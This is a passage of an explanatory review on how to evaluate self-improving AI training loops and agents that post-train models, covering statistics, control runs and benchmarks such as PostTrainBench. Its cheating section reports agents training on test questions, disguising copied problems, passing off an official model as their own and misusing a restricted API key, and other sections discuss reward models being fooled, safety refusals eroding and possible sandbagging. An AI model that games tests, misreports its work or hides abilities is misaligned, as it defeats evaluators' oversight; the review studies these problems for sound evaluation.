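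Two other surveys add questions to the list. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, also ask whether the system keeps its earlier abilities. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, ask whether the system still obeys its safety constraints and whether people can still oversee it.

### The procedure

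1. **Fix the limits.** Before the run, write down the base model, the permitted human input, the tools and the total compute, including the compute for writing and filtering problems. Log every human repair made after the start. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics study in which people made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every new skill the system accepted.
2. **Seal the tests.** Keep one set of problems for decisions during development, such as when to stop, and a separate held-out set that nobody opens until the end. Ideally, someone outside the development team holds the second set.
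3. **Choose an independent grader.** Use a program or an answer key where possible. If a model has to grade, check its verdicts against expert labels on answers written after training, because training may have taught the solver to fool it.
4. **Fix the schedule.** Decide how many rounds to run and test after every one. Plan to go well past the point where gains usually level off, since some loops decline later.
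5. **Repeat the whole loop.** Run it several times from the same base model with different random seeds, and generate new training data each time.
6. **Report everything.** Publish the full curve for every run, including failures, and take the headline score from a step chosen in advance.

The sealed set matters because choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any change that beats the current best score. If each score has an independent random error of 2 points, Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formula gives an average apparent gain of 5 points, and the loop accepts about four of the changes. On a sealed test, the average gain would be zero. In practice, versions tested on the same problems partly share their errors, so the apparent gain is usually smaller.

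A separate test set does not help if the grader misses the same errors as the one used in training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 4B model trained on the approval of a model judge. The share of its answers to school maths problems that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. An answer key exposed the problem, but switching to another company's model as the judge would not have done so.

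Changing the random seed is also not enough to make a rerun independent. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured what caused results to vary in three settings, using three draws of training data and eight training seeds. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. An evaluator who reuses one set of generated problems will therefore underestimate how much a loop's results vary.

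For the last step, an evaluator can follow *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which averages each run's scores at training steps 239 and 259, regardless of the rest of the curve, and then reports the mean and spread across seeds.

### The comparison runs

A rise from the first round to the last has several possible causes besides self-play. Each comparison below tests one of them.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
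| --- | --- |
| Base model with its best prompt | The model only learned to present its answers properly |
| Base model with equal compute for repeated sampling | The same computing power would have done as much without training |
| Same model and algorithm, with human problems and equal compute | Any decent practice problems would have worked as well or better |
| Same loop with a frozen proposer | Learning to write problems contributed nothing |

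The evaluator should put as much effort into the base model's prompt as into the trained model's, choose it using the development problems, and give both models the same length limit and the same program for extracting answers. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran published models under standard conditions. For two of them, the reported and rerun scores on the 2024 AIME differed by 7.9 and 6.1 points, partly because of different ways of averaging attempts. Either gap is as large as many gains reported for self-play.

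An evaluator should report results under two definitions of "equal compute" for sampling. The simpler one gives each model the same number of attempts per test problem. The stricter one also gives the base model the compute that the loop used for training. R-Zero, for example, used 240,000 attempts over three rounds just to label its problems, which is equivalent to 480 extra attempts at each problem in a 500-problem test. If a program can check the answers, a problem counts as solved when any of the base model's attempts passes. Otherwise, the attempts must be reduced to one answer, for instance by majority vote. But training happens only once, so its compute can be spread over all the problems the model is later used for. Over a million problems, those 240,000 attempts amount to about one extra attempt for every four problems, so sampling looks much less attractive for a model that many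 people will use.

Self-play spends part of its compute on writing and filtering problems, so with equal compute the run on human problems gets more training steps. A tie would still be a good result for self-play in subjects where human problems are scarce. If the run on human problems does better, self-play may still improve the model, but it uses compute less efficiently than training on human problems.

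In *Search Self-play* (2025), a solver facing a frozen (untrained) proposer soon earned about 90% of the available reward, which left it little to learn. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), freezing the proposer lowered the score by 2.1 points, freezing the copy of the solver that measured difficulty lowered it by 3.0, and freezing both lowered it by 3.2. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) found that freezing the proposer consistently reduced performance across models and benchmarks, and *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) found that it led to limited gains and some losses on questions that need several searches. All four results come from groups promoting a trained proposer. The size of the effect also varies a good deal, and the drop in Absolute Zero was only 1.4 points.

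A fifth run should use random rewards as a placebo, especially for Qwen models.

### Testing whether the system got better at improving

None of these runs can show that a later proposer is a better teacher than an earlier one. In an ordinary run, the early proposer works only with the early solver, and the late proposer only with the late solver. Suppose solver A is hard to improve and gains 1 point from any proposer, while solver B gains 8 points from any proposer. If the early proposer trained A and the late one trained B, the late proposer would look 7 points better even though both teach equally well. Collecting more runs of the same kind would not fix this.

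Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers each work on identical copies of one system with the same budget. They cite MetaRSI, where the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system and the updated improver added 7.2. In AIDE², which they also cite, the two improvers finished at 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each, and the system's developers called the result inconclusive.

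For self-play, an evaluator could save the proposers from rounds 1 and 5 and use each to train a fresh copy of the base solver. The round-5 proposer might fail only because its problems are too hard for the base solver, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a stronger solver, such as the one from round 4. If the round-5 proposer does better with both solvers, that is good evidence that it has become better at generating training problems. If it does better only with the stronger solver, it has adapted to the solver it trained alongside, which is useful but a weaker claim. Showing that improvement compounds would take several such tests, with the later proposer's advantage growing each time.

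### Is a four-point rise a real gain?

Suppose a base model solves 200 of 500 held-out problems (40%) and the trained model solves 220 (44%). The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from the true value by chance. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points, which means the loop might have made the model slightly worse.

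But the scores are not independent, because both models faced the same problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired scoring, which works from the difference on each problem. If the trained model newly solves g problems and no longer solves l of them, the standard error is

√( [(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²] / n )

With 70 gained and 50 lost, the standard error is 2.2 points. With 30 gained and 10 lost, the rise is still 4 points, but the standard error is only 1.3. The paired calculation uses information that the two totals omit, and it needs no extra data.

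The first case is probably more typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, which is also 2.2 points here.

Much of the remaining noise comes from the model answering the same problem differently on different attempts. On MATH-500, Wang found that this noise was typically more than twice as large as the noise from the choice of problems. If it is exactly twice as large, it accounts for four-fifths of the variance, and averaging eight attempts per problem reduces the standard error to

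2.2 × √(1/5 + 4/5 × 1/8) = 1.2 points

The interval now runs from 1.7 to 6.3, so this trained model is very likely better than the base model. Wang shows the same effect in real training runs on a 500-problem coding benchmark. With paired scoring alone, two runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints as well raised that to 3.5.

All of this concerns one trained model, and a second run of the loop might produce a worse one. Suppose five complete runs gain 1, 7, 4, 2 and 6 points. The mean is again 4, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the standard error is 1.1. With only five runs, the 95% interval has to be wider than usual, extending 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean.

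| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run, scores treated as independent | 3.1 | −2.1 to 10.1 | This trained model |
| One run, paired | 2.2 | −0.3 to 8.3 | This trained model |
| One run, paired, eight attempts | 1.2 | 1.7 to 6.3 | This trained model |
| Five runs of the loop | 1.1 | 0.8 to 7.2 | The loop's average gain on these 500 problems |

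With three runs and the same spread, the last interval would be about −2.3 to 10.3. The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of these 500 problems. An evaluator can include that uncertainty by resampling both runs and problems.

Comparing two training methods takes more runs, because both vary. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) calculates that when scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point difference takes 44 and a 2-point difference takes about 99. By the same rule, a 4-point difference takes about 25. Most loops may vary less. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents trained small models, the standard deviation across three seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points, though one reached 6.9. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes only four runs of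 each method by the same rule, though a couple more would be prudent because the standard deviation is uncertain.

The standard error needs to account for related problems. If the 500 problems are really 100 problems in five versions each, a model that fails one version will often fail the others, so the test provides much less information than 500 unrelated problems would. Miller found that accounting for such groups made the standard error up to three times as large on a popular reading test.

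### Why beating earlier versions proves little

In self-play, the latest version's win rate against earlier ones is a tempting but unreliable measure of progress. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each version beats the one before it every time, even though the fourth is identical to the first.

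Such circles can occur even in high-level Go, which was supposed to be fairly safe from them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly from self-play and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an opponent purely to beat it. The opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The opponent otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to defend against this tactic.

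Playing against a wider range of old opponents did not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting, using another version of the ring attack. KataGo had mostly learned to beat the particular attackers it trained against, so its win rate against them was not good evidence that it had fixed the weakness.

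An evaluator should freeze the final system and train a fresh opponent against it with a stated budget. *GARIP* (2026) does this for several games, using eight seeds and reporting how often the new opponent wins. For a language model, the equivalent is a new proposer that searches for valid problems the frozen solver gets wrong. A program or an expert has to confirm that the problems are valid, or the proposer will get credit for invalid ones.

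Testing a system against a fresh opponent that looks for its gaps measures its worst performance, which can be very different from its usual performance. KataGo had such gaps but was still superhuman against ordinary opponents, so its progress was real. An evaluator therefore needs fixed outside tests to measure progress, as well as the fresh opponent.

### Transfer and lost skills

A self-improvement loop can help a system greatly on the kind of problem it practises and much less on others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a coding agent, the Mendel Gödel Machine, that rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to improve it and gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks, less than a third as much. They also describe a medical system whose average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, even though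 its errors on its own feedback data kept falling. Scores on three of the seven fell in the last round.

Transfer tests should move away from the training problems in stages: new problems of the same type, then a different format, then a different subject. Testing at each round shows whether transfer stops improving before the main score does. The comparison models should take the same tests, since training on human problems may transfer better or worse than self-play.

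Before training starts, the evaluator should also list the abilities that must not decline, and then report them separately, because an average can hide a loss in one ability behind a gain in another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, models trained by Anthropic's Claude Code agent improved from 65.0 to 70.5 on code, while their maths scores fell from 65.3 to 58.7. These are averages over three seeds, and the maths scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 5.6) that the fall could be chance. The evidence for the code gain is much stronger. Side effects will often be harder to measure than the main result because the experiment wasn't designed around them.

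Admitting ignorance is one skill that a model can easily lose in training. Tu and colleagues compared 14B Qwen models on factual questions. The standard version left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left only 103. But on the questions both attempted, the standard version was correct 12.5% of the time and the reinforcement-learning version 10.0%. A third version, which had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, behaved almost the same as the reinforcement-learning version, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. A benchmark that scores blanks and wrong answers equally would not detect this change.

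### Changes in safety behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of models and agents before and after they trained themselves. The released Absolute Zero models all became less safe, though they had trained only on coding tasks. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested it every ten. Safety declined gradually throughout, so a single test at the end would have detected the decline without showing when it began. After training on a curriculum it wrote itself, a computer-using agent stopped refusing some harmful requests and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

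Safety can also change while the weights stay the same. In the same study, a coding agent built on a 480B Qwen model wrote down lessons from its past work and read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Pu, Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which a few misleading tasks led a self-modifying agent to add a standing instruction to skip a web security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. An evaluator should therefore save and inspect everything that passes from one version to the next, including notes, prompts and tools.

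Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety, so a fall in safety after self-play doesn't prove that self-play caused it. If the comparison model trained on human problems becomes just as unsafe, the cause is probably further training in general.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control for agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. Each agent has a twin that does the same tasks but can't change itself. The self-changing agents generally completed more tasks but had safety failures that their twins avoided. However, the researchers searched for tasks on which only the self-changing agent behaved unsafely. The results therefore show that such failures happen and can be traced to earlier changes, but not how common they are in normal use. To estimate that, an evaluator needs a random sample of tasks fixed in advance.

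A small or noisy test will rarely detect a change in safety, so failing to find one does not show that safety is unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how large a change can be and still count as negligible. If the limit is 2 points, the whole confidence interval for the change (usually a 90% interval) has to lie between −2 and +2. The method also compares two samples from the same model, and if it detects "drift" between them, the instrument is faulty.

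### Hidden ability

Under-elicitation means that the evaluator has failed to bring out an ability the model has, perhaps because of a poor prompt, a short time limit or missing tools. It exaggerates the gain from the loop if it affects the base model and hides some of the gain if it affects the trained model. Underestimating the trained model is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

As a check, the evaluator can briefly fine-tune both models on the same small set of correct worked solutions. If a hundred examples bring the base model up to the trained model's score, the loop mostly brought out ability the base model already had. The evaluator should report scores with and without this step, since the examples are extra human input.

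Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to rule out. A model that could recognise a test might answer badly on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions or further training. This would exaggerate the measured gain if it happened before training and hide it if it happened afterwards. Sandbagging seems unlikely in the small base models that most self-play studies use, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a much more capable model.

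Self-play has a particular weakness to sandbagging. If a solver deliberately failed every problem of one type, it would never earn a reward for solving them, and the data gate would discard them as too hard. The loop would then never train the ability the evaluator wanted to measure. Fine-tuning on correct solutions avoids this because the model learns from answers it didn't have to produce. The evaluator can also compare sealed-test scores with results on similar problems during training, and check whether scores drop suddenly when the wording makes it obvious that a problem is a test. If none of these checks finds signs of sandbagging, it is less likely but still possible.

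### When the evaluator cannot train the model

Most of this procedure requires training the model, which outsiders often can't do. If they have access only to a finished commercial model, they can give it sealed tests, measure its refusals and search for failures, but they can't rerun the loop, freeze the proposer or train the same base model on human problems. They may not have the base model at all, in which case they can measure the system's ability but not how much of it came from self-improvement.

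Research on open systems shows how much access matters. Wang, Gleave and colleagues could query KataGo's network on any position, though they never used its weights directly, and KataGo's developer had published versions from its whole training history. This access let the team train their attacker against progressively stronger opponents. Shao, Ren and colleagues could follow the decline in Absolute Zero's safety step by step because its code was public.

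For a closed model, the developer could run the experiment under a plan that an outside evaluator fixes in advance. The evaluator would keep the sealed problems, choose the random seeds and receive every saved version, along with logs of human changes and compute. Without the compute logs, a developer could run the loop many times and hand over only the best result. If a loop produces no gain on average, but its gains have a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, the best of ten runs would typically show a gain of about 3.8 points, almost the whole rise in the worked example.

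The other obstacle is the amount of compute required. Five runs each of the full loop, the human-data comparison, the frozen proposer and the random-reward control make 20 training runs. That is feasible for a 4B model but perhaps not for a 32B model like the one in Self-play SWE-RL. A developer could do the full set on a smaller model from the same family and a single run on the large one. The small-model results would help interpret the large model's result, but they couldn't establish how much the large model's gains vary between runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng advise researchers who can't repeat a run to limit their claim to the one they observed.

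Regulators may want assurance that a training loop is not improving a model beyond some level. Even full access does not provide this assurance, and the earlier survey by Chen, Wang and Qu found no published method that can. A run that produces little improvement shows only what one loop achieved with one budget, and a better proposer or a longer run might achieve more.

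## Can AI agents run the training process themselves?

In most of the self-play loops described so far, people chose the training method and wrote the code, while the model supplied problems and attempted solutions. An AI agent can also do the engineer's work of finding data, writing the training code, starting the runs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. The agent usually trains a different, smaller model, so success shows that the agent can do some of the work of AI development. Testing whether an agent can also make itself a better developer requires a separate experiment.

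### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU (a chip widely used for AI). The agent gets no starter code, data or settings, and can use any training method. It submits one trained model, which the researchers score on the benchmark's test questions. The study uses four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks, so testing an agent on every combination takes 28 runs.

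In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Gemma solved none of the first 20. The agent found a dataset of coding exercises on the web, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled HumanEval's problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, with 38% of its steps complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fetched a missing configuration file that the evaluation needed. Gemma then scored 28.7%. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The fees for using the agent came to $4.62.

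Agents may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the scoring code or submit a different model from the one provided. A language model checks each run's code and data for violations. If it finds one, the run receives the untrained model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

1 / (official version's score − base model's score)

where the official version is the one that the model's own developer post-trained and released. The weights make the benchmarks count equally in one sense: an agent that matches the official version on any one of them adds about 6.2 points to its overall score. A single point on AIME is worth three times as much as a point on BFCL, a test of calling tools correctly, because official training raises AIME scores much less.

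The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. These are its results, averaged over the four base models, with the weights that the formula gives:

| Benchmark | Weight | Base model | Base model with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 23% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
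| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 18% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 9% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 7% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent closed about a third of the gap between the base models and the official versions. Much of that gain probably came from better formatting. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but the base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in a form the scoring program could read. An agent that only taught its model to name one of the four options at random would add 3.7 points to its overall score.

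The "with examples" column is stronger evidence for the same point. Rank and colleagues showed the untrained models a few worked examples and dropped the chat formatting, which raised the average score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 beat that by 5.1 points, but the tool-calling benchmark alone contributed 5.5 points, so on the other six benchmarks together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a better prompt. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, but think that going much further will require harder methods such as reinforcement learning.

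Agents beat the official versions in three of the pairings. On tool calls, their version of Gemma scored 89% against the official version's 67%, and their version of SmolLM3 scored 91% against 84%. On GPQA, their version of Gemma scored 33% against 31%. The official versions also have to handle conversation, many languages and safety, whereas the agent could sacrifice everything else to score well on one benchmark.

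The runners-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.6%) and GPT-5.2 (21.4%), were too close to Opus 4.6 to rank reliably, since scores varied by about 2 points between repeated runs. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own Codex tool and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

Almost all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents spent most of their time adjusting data and settings, and many stopped well before the ten-hour limit.

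### Cheating

The judge raised 23 flags for contaminated data across five agents. The most common violation was training on the test itself. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, and a comment in its code listed overfitting as the aim. Opus 4.6 copied benchmark problems into its training data and in one case added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work.

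Another violation looks more like forgetting. The researchers gave agents an OpenAI key for scoring and forbade any other use of it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the rule two and a half hours into a run. At about hour seven, after repeated failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

Some contamination could also be an honest mistake, because the "train" section of BFCL's public dataset contains the test questions. Other cases are hard to classify. For example, Opus 4.6 studied which BFCL questions its model got wrong and then wrote training data aimed at those errors. A human engineer might do the same with a development set, but these questions were the ones used to score the model.

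In earlier trials, one agent edited the scoring code and another downloaded an official model. Rank and colleagues responded by making the prompts stricter and adding the judge, which they admit can miss violations or report ones that did not occur. Its penalties can also distort the scores. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags, eight of them on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If those eight runs received the base model's score, as the rules require, that would help explain its poor HumanEval result.

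Rank and colleagues point out that the best agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often for cheating, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their figures support this only weakly. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5 scored just 10.3%, but it cheated on four different benchmarks in only 28 runs, so its rate was at least as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags.

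### Can later scores be compared with these?

Rank and colleagues plan to replace benchmarks as agents master them and to add newer base models, so a PostTrainBench score will mean little unless the test version is given. The original setup was still in use in November 2026. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests agents built on newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 28 pairings, with ten hours on one 80 GB GPU for each. Results from that setup are comparable with those from March if the weights, prompts and cheating checks are also the same.

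The kind of system that people enter has changed. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that add structure to the agent's work. DataMaster organises the search for training data and keeps a record of what worked. AutoTrainess gives the agent ready-made steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. According to *TrainExplorer*, these steps incorporate human expertise. A higher score from such a system therefore partly reflects what its designers knew. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of practice tasks, so that a model can learn post-training from records of earlier attempts.

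OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on what it calls PostTrainBench Lite. This score can't be compared with the 51.1% that the official versions scored in March, because the launch announcement doesn't explain which models and benchmarks the Lite version includes, how it weights them, or what the official versions would score on it.

### OpenAI's RSI Index

The Lite test appears beside a broader measure, the RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement), which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a set of internal evaluations based on real research tasks: debugging research systems, speeding up kernels (the small programs that run on AI chips), improving training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, followed by Terra and Luna. The announcement gives these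 scores:

| Evaluation | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research debugging | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| KernelGen | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.7 | 1.7 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

Sol's index is 16.2 points above GPT-5.5's, and Sol did better on all four listed tests. The largest rise, almost 32 points, was in kernels. The cheaper Terra matched or beat Sol at post-training and NanoGPT, so these abilities don't simply increase with model size.

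A plain average of the four tests would give Sol 47.3, so the index must be calculated another way. Luna trails GPT-5.5 on three of the tests and leads by less than a point on the fourth, debugging, yet its index is slightly higher. If the index were a weighted average of these four tests, debugging would need well over half the weight. More likely, the index includes other tests or rescales the scores before combining them.

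Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula. The Chinese technology site Huxiu makes this point in a long introduction to the subject, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026; roughly, "How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?"). It also warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate or as progress towards recursive self-improvement. Without repeated runs or error bars, outsiders also can't tell whether the 1.6-point gap between Sol and Terra is meaningful.

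The index has not become a regular series either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a later and stronger model, doesn't include it in its results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

### How Sol trained Luna

OpenAI also used Sol for a real job, post-training Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a "fairly under-specified prompt" to ask Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything ran properly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

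Another employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's task was to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

That is a substantial saving, up to four weeks of one skilled person's time, and the result was a commercial product. But the existing configuration had already settled most of the difficult choices, such as what to train on and what to reward. Luna is also smaller and weaker than the model that trained it, so this was not a case of a system building its own successor. To judge the quality of Sol's work, one would want to compare Luna with a version trained by engineers from the same configuration, but OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

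### Improving a model that is already good

Vals AI, an independent company, runs a separate, similarly named test called the *Vals RSI Index*. The index, updated in October 2026, averages scores on four tasks: compressing text, training a small language model, improving the software around an AI judge, and post-training. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 matches a reference result achieved by people or a leading model, and 1 is the theoretical best. The top agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averages about 0.38, compared with 0.27 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

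The post-training task is harder than PostTrainBench, even though the agent gets far more resources (30 hours, 16 GPUs and $100 to spend on other models). The starting model, a 35B version of Qwen3.6, already answers 35.4% of the test's financial research questions correctly, so teaching it to format its answers won't achieve much. Of the 27 agents tested, only seven submitted a better model than the one they received, and three of those gained less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance on 126 questions. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the score to 44.5%, compared with 59.4% for the reference, a leading commercial model.

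Many agents made the model worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well on OpenAI's Lite test, finished at 33.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500, chose a version that completed simulated tasks smoothly, and ended at 3.5%. Kimi K3 found that every version it trained was worse than the original, so it returned the original.

Successful agents were better at diagnosing problems. Claude Opus 5 noticed that the model left out a required detail in about 84% of its early searches, generated examples that targeted this mistake, and reached 42.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions, rejected both because their answers were no better, and submitted the original weights with better instructions for financial questions. It scored 40.0%, the fourth-best result on a post-training test, without changing the weights.

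By contrast, every agent improved on the starting program in the language-model task, and three beat the published human reference of 0.85 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Their programs train for half an hour on one H100, while the human result needed 175 hours on an older chip. But the human result dates from 2019, and the agents could use techniques that researchers have invented since. Vals AI finds that the best submissions mostly combined and tuned known methods.

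Newer models were not always better at these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 beat Opus 5 at improving the AI judge, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol at training a language model. Each result comes from a single run, so some of these reversals may be luck.

Agents again avoided reinforcement learning. Vals AI names three, including Opus 5, that instead had stronger models write examples for the Qwen model to imitate. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task that rules out such imitation. The agent has 12 hours on four GPUs to turn GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, into a coding agent by reinforcement learning alone. It starts with a very basic framework and has to build the rest. The model being trained issues a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer) runs it and returns the output, and the model issues its next command. When the attempt ends, a fixed verifier calculates the reward.

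The design also guards against some of the cheating that PostTrainBench found. There are 655 tasks for training and 73 for checking progress, and half of the final measure comes from 100 software problems that the agent never sees. The researchers also prepared a human baseline by adapting an existing recipe to use the same coding software as the agents and leave out a training technique that the agents are not allowed to use.

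### Is an improved system better at improving?

All these tests measure how well an agent improves some other model or program. Recursive improvement also requires an agent to produce a system that is better than itself at making improvements. The swap test described earlier for proposers can check for this in whole research agents. Suppose system A produces system B, and each then improves identical copies of a third system on the same budget. If A's copies gain 4 points on average and B's gain 6, over enough runs to rule out luck, B is the better improver.

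PostTrainBench already supplies half of this. It gave three Claude models the same base models, time limit and hardware, and scores rose with each newer model, from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5 two months later and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's staff, not Sonnet 4.5, produced Opus 4.6, with some help from AI, so the rise doesn't show a system getting better at improving itself. OpenAI's index has the same limitation.

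Even a clear win for B would not prove that gains compound, because improvements may become harder to find as systems get better. If they are twice as hard to find in B as in the common test system, B will add only 3 points to its own successor, less than the 4 that A added. Huxiu's article makes a similar argument. It concludes that systems can now run a bounded improvement loop by themselves, but that there is not yet enough public evidence of recursive gains.

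Unlike the agents in PostTrainBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, modifies itself by rewriting its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, has it write a change to itself, and tests the result on programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, while its underlying language model stayed the same. Rank and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of recursive self-improvement in coding agents.

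Its developers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and this version did worse. This is evidence that later agents were better at making improvements, which is plausible because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. It is not a full test, because the comparison was between two whole runs in which the improvers soon had different agents to work on. An early lucky change in one run could account for part of the difference. A cleaner experiment would have the first and last agents from the archive each improve the same set of unfamiliar agents several times.

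Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. In Weco's system, AIDE², an outer agent repeatedly rewrote the software of an inner agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent produced seven successively better versions, and the result beat software that experts had tuned by hand for two years. According to Huxiu, the improvement carried over to tasks the system had not seen.

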